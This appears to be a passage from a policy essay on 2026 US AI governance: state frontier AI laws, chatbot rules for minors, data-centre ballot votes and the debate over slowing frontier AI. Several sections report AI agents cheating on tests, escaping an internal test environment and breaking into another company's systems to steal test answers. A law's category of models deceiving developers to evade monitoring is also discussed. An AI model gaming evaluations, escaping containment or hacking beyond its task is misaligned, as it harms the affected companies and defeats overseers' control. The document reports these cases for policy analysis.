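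California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) also lists duties to publish a report before releasing a new model and to report critical safety incidents. The law does not require developers to withhold a model that they find dangerous in their own tests.

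### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

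Illinois restored both in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The table gives the main terms of each law as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Status |
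|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and users of decision software | Reasonable care, yearly assessments, reasons and appeals | 90 days after finding discrimination | $20,000 per violation | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of decision software | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | None | $20,000 per violation | Starts 1 January 2027 |
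| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety plan, model reports, risk summaries, whistleblower protection | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Safety plan, model reports, registration, fees to fund oversight | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
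| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in revenue | Safety plan, risk assessment, whistleblower protection, yearly audit | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027, audits a year later |

None of these laws lets an injured person sue under it. The fines are also closer in size than they seem. Colorado's consumer protection act counts each affected consumer as a separate violation, so an employer that failed to notify 50 rejected applicants could face fines of $20,000 for each, or $1 million in total, as much as a frontier developer's first fine. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is a much smaller share for the largest developers.

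### How incidents entered the argument

When Wiener and his colleagues in New York and Illinois wrote these laws, they had to argue mostly from what AI systems might do. By September 2026 they could point to reports of AI agents working out how to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the five sponsors cite these incidents as "a warning shot to us all".

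The governors of California and New York had signed their laws by the end of 2025, before the incidents, so the incidents cannot explain why the states acted. The laws' sponsors used the incidents to ask for a further step, in which the leading AI companies would agree among themselves to develop AI more slowly and outsiders would check that they comply. The sponsors say this should not replace government action, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. They do not mention a role for the public in the companies' negotiations.

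This argument uses documented events to support a policy aimed at future capabilities, so it does not fit neatly into either framing. The evidence is also modest, because an agent that hacks a company has shown that it can get out of control, but not that it could kill 50 people.

The sponsors' laws may miss some of these warnings. While SB 53 was before the legislature, its supporters narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In the final text, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company whose agent broke into another firm's network without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer might therefore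 have nothing to report. A law meant to prevent disasters would work better if it also required companies to report near misses.

### Why the laws had different fates

Politicians do not seem simply to prefer one subject to the other. In 2024 Colorado's Senate passed its discrimination bill by 28 votes to 7, while California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. The two kinds of law have since become more similar, as both states gave up a duty of reasonable care and settled for requiring companies to disclose information.

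The number of organisations that must comply explains more. Colorado's law reached any employer, bank, landlord or hospital in the state that used the software, and many of them had lobbyists and a plausible complaint about paperwork. The frontier laws reach a handful of very large companies. In California, Governor Newsom signed a frontier bill, SB 53, at the end of September 2025, then in mid-October vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated employers' use of automated decisions about workers. He objected that SB 7's notice requirements would burden any business using even innocuous tools.

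Whether a bill addresses discrimination or catastrophic risk may indirectly affect its chances of becoming law, by changing how many companies it regulates. A law on discrimination can hardly avoid regulating the employers and lenders that use the software, whereas a law on catastrophic risk can be limited to the companies that build the models. But regulating few companies does not guarantee that a bill becomes law, since SB 1047 would have applied to very few and still failed.

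That failure points to industry opposition, but this is not really a separate cause, because companies object to particular duties. They accepted laws that require them to publish their own safety commitments, and even audits that check whether they keep them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, though trade groups criticised it. The Illinois bill passed by 110 votes to 0 and 52 to 5 in the two chambers, as Tech Jacks Solutions reported. In both states, companies resisted a general duty to prevent harm, which would have let a state's lawyers decide afterwards whether they had been careful enough. Colorado's technology association dropped its opposition once the duty of care was removed.

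So a discrimination law that covered few businesses and imposed light duties should pass easily, and a catastrophic-risk law that covered thousands of businesses should struggle to pass. No state has tried a catastrophic-risk law that broad. Laws on children's chatbots are similar to the narrow discrimination law, though they address a different present harm.

### Chatbots and minors

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and later testified for SB 243, a California bill. Newsom signed it in October 2025, less than nine months after it was introduced. SB 243 was one of more than a dozen AI laws California enacted that year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

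SB 243 has applied since January 2026 to companies that offer companion chatbots. They must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, including referral to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must tell the user every three hours to take a break and remind them that the chatbot is not human. For these users, they must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Families can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, a right that neither Colorado's laws nor the frontier laws created. New York had already passed its own rules for companion chatbots, which took effect in November 2025.

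In this case an affected person did more than advise, because Garcia's testimony gave legislators a named victim and a sequence of events they could trace to a product. The law also applied to few companies, and hardly anyone wanted to argue against it in public. But a sympathetic case was not enough to secure a stricter bill, AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and Newsom said it might amount to a complete ban for minors.

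### What a federal override would do

Federal law can *pre-empt*, or override, state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law overriding them. The order criticised Colorado's discrimination law. It also said the proposed federal law should not override state protections for children.

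An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, on terms described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A single national rule is reasonable in principle. Polis himself had asked for one in 2024, because a company that faces fifty different laws may spend more on lawyers than on safety. But the three frontier laws are so alike that a developer could comply with all of them by following the strictest. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework".

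A federal law could replace the frontier laws fairly easily, because it would bind the same few companies and could impose the same duties. New York has prepared for this by letting its regulator accept federal rules on incident reports in place of the state's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If Congress overrode these laws without replacing them, little would remain, because no older state law makes a developer publish a safety plan. The companies could again decide for themselves what to disclose.

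People who face discrimination would keep more of their protection, as long as Congress overrode only laws written specifically for AI. Colorado's general ban on discrimination would still apply to an employer that used software to choose its staff, but people would lose the notices and explanations that the AI laws require.

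## Data-centre votes in the November 2026 US elections

Legislators, companies and advocacy groups negotiated most of the terms of the state AI laws. But many Americans could vote directly on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about them and chose to limit data centres in all but one.

Data centres involve both present harms and expected future capabilities. Companies build them because they expect AI systems to become more capable and more people to pay for the results. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that data centres use 4 to 5% of US electricity, and that the Electric Power Research Institute projects 9 to 17% by 2030. The harms come sooner than the expected capabilities and fall on people who live near the site, drink from the same water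 supply or pay bills to the same utility.

Some of the costs come from uncertainty, because that forecast covers such a wide range. Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on power plants for expected data centres, and only half of the demand arrives. If 500,000 households have to pay for the unused half, each owes $2,000 over the life of the plants, whether or not they eventually benefit from AI.

Companies also have a strong reason to hurry. Cleanview, an energy-data firm that Gaffney cites, estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt of power. At that rate, a company that opens a 1,000-megawatt site a year late forgoes $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue. Companies will therefore pay a great deal to avoid waiting for a new power line or a permit.

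### What the measures asked

Voters favoured limits in 40 of the 41 measures on the ballot on 3 November. They had also favoured limits in all six measures voted on earlier in the year, so some reports give the total as 46 out of 47. The law professor Aziz Huq uses the larger figure and places the votes in "some thirteen states". According to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), the thirteen states cover all 50 of the year's measures, including three due in December. Two of those three are in Arkansas, which seems to have had no earlier vote, so the 47 probably come from twelve states.

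The table sorts the November measures by what a yes vote would have done. The results are from the election tracker Ballotpedia, as published in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Effect of a yes vote | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | All passed |
| Ban large data centres, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | All passed |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | All passed |
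| Require a public vote on certain large projects | 2 | Both passed |
| Bring in zoning rules | 2 | Both passed |
| Require financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
| Advise officials against data centres | 2 | Both passed |
| Advise officials in favour of data centres | 7 | All failed |
| Rezone land so that a developer could build | 4 | All failed |
| Allow data centres in an area, or keep the terms for talks with a developer | 2 | Both failed |
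| Add a review of industrial projects, including data centres | 1 | Failed |

The last row, Harwood, North Dakota, is the only result that favoured developers. Huq writes that voters "rejected" new construction in the other places, but this is slightly too strong because nine of the 41 measures were advisory and several others set conditions that a developer could meet. There were also fewer places than measures, since all four rezoning votes were in Wilmington, Ohio, over one proposed $6 billion project.

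Voters unsure about a ballot question often vote no, which could explain why 13 measures favourable to data centres failed but cannot explain why 27 restrictions passed. For this reason, Redbud Consulting's results tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, let readers group the measures by the effect of a yes vote.

The places that voted were not typical, however. In a September count of 38 measures, residents had put 31 on the ballot by petition, so most of these places already had an organised opposition. Even so, the margins were wide. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures sided against data centres. Ohio held 21 of the votes, and several of its towns passed bans with more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

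### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Tennessee and Mississippi held no votes on data centres, although Mahoney traces the national opposition largely to Memphis. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, opened its first Colossus data centre in South Memphis in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines. Black-led groups, including Memphis Community Against Pollution, objected to the exhaust and the lack of public oversight. The turbines had been running for months when the county health department held a public hearing in April 2025. The department approved a permit for 15 of them that July.

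A month later, the *TIME* investigation *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) linked the site to surges in pollution in a historically Black part of the city. The area also has an oil refinery and other heavy industry, so it is hard to attribute any one person's illness to the turbines. Neighbours have since brought a federal class action, according to *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center* (Akers).

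xAI put the computers for its second data centre, Colossus 2, in Memphis and the main power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The grid could not deliver enough electricity in time, so the company brought in portable turbines. Mississippi's regulator had decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without an air permit. The exemption saved xAI time, but it also removed a step at which people living near a large polluter usually get notice and a chance to comment.

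Gaffney visited Taylor Logsdon, who bought a house in the nearby Colonial Hills neighbourhood for $79,000 about eleven years ago. Logsdon's children say the noise keeps them awake, despite a $7 million sound wall. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she does not believe the family could afford to move.

Residents also had trouble finding out how many turbines there were. A lawsuit in April 2026 alleged that there were 27. *xAI Adds Additional Turbines To Southaven Site* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Southern Environmental Law Center learned of 46 on 6 May and 57 on 15 May. By July, state regulators counted 69, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. Together they could produce about 1,775 megawatts, as much as the state's largest power plants.

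Journalists and campaigners gathered much of the public evidence. In February, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) used aerial images to report that xAI was running turbines in defiance of federal rules. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the plant can emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. These figures are potential emissions, not measurements from Colonial Hills.

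### How the courts and the regulator ruled

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed the April lawsuit under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens sue polluters. The NAACP claims that xAI needed permits and the best available pollution controls before switching on the turbines. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security.

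On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the NAACP's pollution case against xAI but ruled that the department could not end a citizen's lawsuit on its own authority, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that within days the department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department does have that power.

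On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's clean-air plan, which weakens the argument that portable machines need no permit. But the ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

Residents did worse with the state regulator. Mississippi's environment department had issued permits for a permanent power plant in Southaven, and opponents challenged them. The department heard the challenge itself. After two days of testimony, it ruled on 10 November that it had made no mistake, according to Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*.

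The Dutch parents faced a similar obstacle when the tax authority held the files they needed. The Mississippi plaintiffs could at least go to federal court without waiting for a regulator. But xAI installed the first Southaven turbines in August 2025, and more than a year later no court has decided whether they are legal.

### The case for building

Supporters of data centres point to jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax. Building-trades unions back many projects because construction can employ electricians, pipefitters and other skilled workers for years. This is a serious argument in towns that have lost a factory, such as Janesville, Wisconsin, where the developer Viridian Partners proposed an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus on the site of a General Motors plant that closed in 2008. But a finished data centre needs far fewer workers than its construction or a car factory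 of the same size.

The tax benefits of a data centre depend on the terms of the deal. It can pay a small town a lot in property tax, but many states and cities give part of the money back. Ruddock cites an estimate from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion. A town can bargain for better terms, as Perry, Ohio, tried to do by requiring financial guarantees, whereas a ban that prevents the nuisance also gives up the revenue.

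Campaigners in Ohio tried to put a statewide data-centre ban on the ballot. Lindsey Short told members in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026) that the state "should not slam the door on major technology investment", but acknowledged that there were reasons for the frustration. The campaign failed to collect the 413,487 signatures it needed by July, and its backers now hope for a vote in November 2027.

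The argument from national competition appeared most clearly in the Southaven case. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The federal government was citing AI's growing abilities, usually given as a reason for caution, as a reason to keep unpermitted turbines running. The Pentagon may be right that it needs Grok, but it is also a customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million, and Grok's developer might still have been able to fit pollution controls. If the whole country benefits from speed, it could pay for quieter and cleaner power, or for Logsdon's family to move.

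### What a binding vote gives residents

A binding vote gives residents far more power than the consultations in Amsterdam or before the Paris summit. In Janesville, residents won a rule requiring voter approval for any project on the old factory site that costs more than $450 million. If voters reject one plan, the next needs a new referendum, according to Ballotpedia. On Arnstein's ladder of participation, a veto counts as delegated power, the second-highest rung, while the nine advisory questions are closer to consultation.

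A veto can also improve a project. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, required a public vote on developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and set standards for their effect on the community. Developers there now have a reason to negotiate with residents before drawing up plans, or to design smaller projects.

But not everyone can get a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records several attempts that failed:

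- In Independence, Missouri, the city refused a petition against tax incentives for a data centre, and a judge agreed that the law did not allow a referendum on them.
- In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.
- In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 signatures and needed about 5,000.

Town boundaries also limit what a local vote can do. A vote in Memphis could have stopped the computers but could not have regulated the power plant in Southaven, which is in another state. Even within a town, the people most affected may be outvoted. If 500 of a town's 10,000 voters live close enough to hear the turbines, and the plant's taxes would lower everyone's bills, the other 9,500 could approve it over their neighbours' objections.

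A ban may also move the harm elsewhere. A developer that still expects demand for AI will look for another site, and the town that rejected the project has no say over where it goes. The easiest site may be where residents have no right to petition, or lack the money and lawyers to use that right. Mahoney reports that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour. It is too early to know where the projects that lost in November will go.

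### Beyond the town

Huq argues in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* that local opposition is not enough. The argument is persuasive for problems that cross town lines, because a single town cannot set electricity rates, decide who pays for new power lines or write air pollution rules for its neighbours. A town has even less influence over what companies do with the models they train. An AI system that screens job applicants in Granville, Ohio, will work the same way whether its computers are there or in Texas.

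Local votes can nevertheless build support for wider rules. State decisions can also prompt local votes. MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy, reports that communities turned to ballot measures after Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium. The incoming governors of Maine and Georgia, Hannah Pingree and Keisha Lance Bottoms, have both called for a pause. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after campaigning for a moratorium that would last until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights.

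Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Restrictions on that scale would be much harder to avoid by moving to another county, and might slow AI development. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* warns that the effect on AI capacity "could be substantial", because companies design the largest sites for training and running AI models. Developers could respond by building abroad or getting more work out of each chip, so restricting 45% of planned capacity would not necessarily reduce computing power by the same proportion.

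### Were people voting on AI or on their bills?

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Manish Bapna, who leads the environmental group NRDC, writes in *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet* that 75% of Americans would now oppose a data centre near them, whereas 51% were broadly receptive to one just over a year earlier. The two figures come from different pollsters, so different wording may explain part of the change. But an NBC News exit poll in November also found high opposition, at 76%. In Ohio, a Bowling Green State University poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) found 71% support for a temporary ban on new data centres.

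None of these figures shows whether people object to AI or to the data centres themselves. The NBC poll also found that 56% of voters considered "AI and data centres" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but someone worried about losing a job to AI could have given that answer, and so could someone worried about the water supply.

Organisers' accounts suggest that costs mattered most to voters. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Ruddock likewise describes candidates linking data centres to the cost of living. The measures mostly concern size and resources. A common threshold is 25 megawatts of power, which would stop a large site whether it was for streaming video or training Grok.

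Bapna thinks the backlash comes from both frustration with how companies build data centres and distrust of the AI they power. That is plausible, since Americans polled that autumn also said AI was developing too fast. Distrust of AI may make people less willing to tolerate a noisy data centre nearby, even if they would not vote against AI alone. The votes are therefore weak evidence of what voters want from AI policy in general. Some environmental groups support halting advanced AI, but no town asked its voters about that.

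A survey experiment could separate the two motives. Researchers would describe the same building, with the same noise, water use and effect on bills, to two randomly assigned groups. They would tell one group that it would train AI models and the other that it would store hospital records. If 76% opposed the AI site and 70% opposed the hospital site, most of the objection would be to the building. If opposition to the hospital site fell to 40%, developers could not expect to win people over with quieter turbines and lower bills alone.

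## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

In the second half of 2026, companies, governments and rights groups were divided over how fast companies should develop AI. Nobody held a vote on the question, although American towns could vote on data centres. Several company leaders asked for rules that would slow their own work. Some of their longest-standing critics thought this was a trick, while others wanted to stop the work altogether.

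### From the July letter to the November proposals

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

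The AI workers wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter followed an incident that had alarmed people inside and outside the companies. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the test answers. Hugging Face had discovered and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

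On 12 September Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The first reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei acknowledged that it hurt nobody and did little economic harm, but feared that within 6 to 12 months more capable agents behaving the same way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

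Like the sponsors of the state frontier laws, Amodei used a documented event to support a forecast. The damage later agents could cause depends on how capable they become and how well potential victims defend themselves.

Amodei thought that slowing AI made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are far more useful for this, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

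1. **Embedded evaluators:** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination:** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

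Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Those supervisors represent a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR, his example of an evaluator, has no such powers.

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported Amodei, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). Gibson (2026) wrote in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the idea of a global slowdown was gaining traction.

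In November, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

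The effect of a speed limit depends on how often companies build much stronger models. Suppose a company would otherwise produce one every 120 days and could do nothing useful while waiting. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 days and a 90-day wait to 210, so the company would produce about two such models a year instead of three. In practice, its engineers would keep working with the older model, so the slowdown would be smaller. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, which would lengthen the cycle by only 12% on the same assumptions.

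### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Timnit Gebru thinks AI companies issue their warnings to achieve this. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) summarises her argument that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as "superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable they are. Gebru says these executives are lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

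The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also reject the warnings. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) complain that policymakers "who should know better" are falling for Big Tech's narrative. They quote Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which groups together people who fear AI and people who promote it, since both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. The book calls the evidence for the disaster scenarios thin or nonexistent.

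Their reading list includes an article disputing that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". Some of this disagreement is about responsibility. The word "escaped" suggests that the software was to blame, but OpenAI built the models, chose the test and failed to contain them. Blaming the company also gives a court someone to hold liable. Still, the software broke into a company that nobody had told it to attack, so there is now some evidence of danger, though of something far short of extinction. A system can be unreliable, as Gebru says, and still be good enough at hacking for its unreliability to matter.

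The charge of capture could be right even if the danger is real. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a critic would expect market leaders to want. None of his five principles concerns liability, although Gebru and many rights groups give it high priority. But he also wants the law to require outside testing and let the government block risky training, so his proposals look more like an attempt to shape regulation than to escape it. Legislators could adopt his testing requirement and add liability rules.

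In an interview with *Wired* that Bender and colleagues recommend, Gebru also said the talk of doom was "meant to distract us". Executives may intend that, but experiments have found little sign that such talk distracts the public.

### Believing the danger but not the companies

Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, responded with its *Statement* (2026) two days after Amodei's first essay. In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, said people could not trust the AI industry to regulate itself but should believe that the technology was dangerous. Greer wanted strict rules to hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and to prevent future harm.

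Executives may exaggerate a danger for profit, but this position avoids the mistake of treating their exaggeration as evidence that the danger is absent. Greer also did not have to rely on executives, since Hugging Face had discovered the July intrusion itself.

Greer also said lawmakers should listen to independent experts, researchers, civil society and "the communities most impacted". She wanted rules that would not entrench the largest companies or undermine open source models, which anyone can download and modify. Such rules are difficult to combine with a general slowdown, because regulators can inspect a few large companies but cannot recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it.

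### The call for a moratorium

On 29 September a coalition called for a *moratorium* on frontier AI, which would halt its development, deployment and sale until governments and companies meet certain conditions. The coalition had more than 60 signatories, including organisations and individual experts, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They work on subjects including digital rights, labour, racial and gender justice, education and the environment. One signatory, the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda, published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

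Three years earlier, groups with similar concerns had told Rishi Sunak that the Bletchley summit was too focused on speculation about existential risk. The 2026 signatories cited that risk themselves, but cautiously, attributing it to experts. They then stated in their own voice that AI was already enabling mass fraud, accelerating surveillance and weapons systems, and eliminating entry-level jobs. They treated the developers' call for a slowdown as "a significant admission". The call may have changed some minds, or given the groups a chance to ask for binding rules they already wanted.

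They asked governments to impose the moratorium immediately and begin negotiating a binding treaty, companies to stop work on frontier models, and investors to pause their financing. The table sorts the five conditions for lifting the moratorium by the kind of problem each part addresses.

| Condition | Present harms | Future capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Independent certification before release | Assessment against human rights standards | Assessment against safety standards; containment and shutdown mechanisms |
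| Transparency on safety | Disclosure of serious incidents and corrective action | Disclosure of identified risks, failed tests and safety spending |
| Human rights and environmental due diligence | A duty to prevent and address harm throughout the supply chain, with civil and criminal liability | Only indirectly, because liability also discourages recklessness |
| Ban on dangerous capabilities | Not addressed | A ban on abilities that nobody can reliably control, including runaway self-improvement |
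| Strict controls in critical sectors | Limits on AI in fields such as health and finance | Only indirectly |

The ban on dangerous capabilities addresses future problems, the conditions on due diligence and critical sectors mainly address present ones, and certification and transparency address both. Due diligence could help the low-paid workers who label training data and the families living beside the turbines in Southaven. The controls on critical sectors resemble the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

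The moratorium addresses present harms less well than its conditions do. It would stop frontier models, but many documented harms come from much simpler software. Neither the Dutch tax authority's risk model nor Amsterdam's was close to the frontier. People harmed by such systems would benefit only if governments also applied the due diligence and sector rules to ordinary software.

Tying the two together gives the groups leverage, because companies with billions at stake would have a reason to press governments for human rights rules. It also makes the moratorium harder to end, because a developer that had solved containment would still have to wait while governments debated rules for software in banks and hospitals. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build might welcome that delay, but a government that expects large benefits from AI would probably refuse to start the moratorium.

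The definition of frontier AI would also be hard to apply. The signatories define it as advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm". This definition will not go out of date as quickly as the computing thresholds in Europe and California. But someone would have to assess a model to know whether the ban covered it, and the ban begins with development, before there is a finished model to assess.

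### The costs of slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown make two main arguments, about lost benefits and about China. Amodei accepts both as reasons not to stop altogether. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who are ill now are also an affected community, and a delay could harm them just as a faulty benefits system harms claimants.

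The disagreement depends on how much people think a delay would reduce the chance of disaster, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI-designed treatments will save 3 million lives a year once they arrive, and slowing down delays them by a year, so 3 million people die who would have been saved. If a disaster would kill 300 million people, the delay must reduce its chance by one percentage point to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes. Someone who thinks the chance is only 0.1% without a delay will oppose slowing down, while someone who thinks a year of research would cut it from 10% to 5% will strongly support it.

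The example probably overstates the harm Amodei's plan would do, because scientists could keep using existing models while companies waited to build new ones. It fits the moratorium better, since the moratorium would also stop the deployment and sale of frontier models. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, a short delay might not improve safety enough to justify even a small harm.

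The argument about China is that a country that slows down will lose its lead. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and new rules halve their pace, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. After 16 months, the Americans will have made eight months' worth of progress and the Chinese 16, which erases the lead. The lead would last longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American advances, or if export controls deprive them of chips. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking an agreement with China on safety.

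The moratorium's supporters answer this objection by calling for a global moratorium. That would work if China joined and inspectors could verify that it had stopped. But the supporters want governments to impose the moratorium immediately and negotiate the treaty afterwards, so the first countries to comply would have to trust the others. Nolan reports that some experts prefer an arrangement like nuclear arms control, in which each side limits itself and verifies that the other does too. Amodei says the White House has already taken a small step in that direction by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

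### How far the demands overlap

Months before the July letter, a much broader coalition had agreed on rules for both present and future AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has more than 900 individual signatories and the backing of 313 organisations. The signatories include Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute organised the declaration and groups its 33 principles into five themes.

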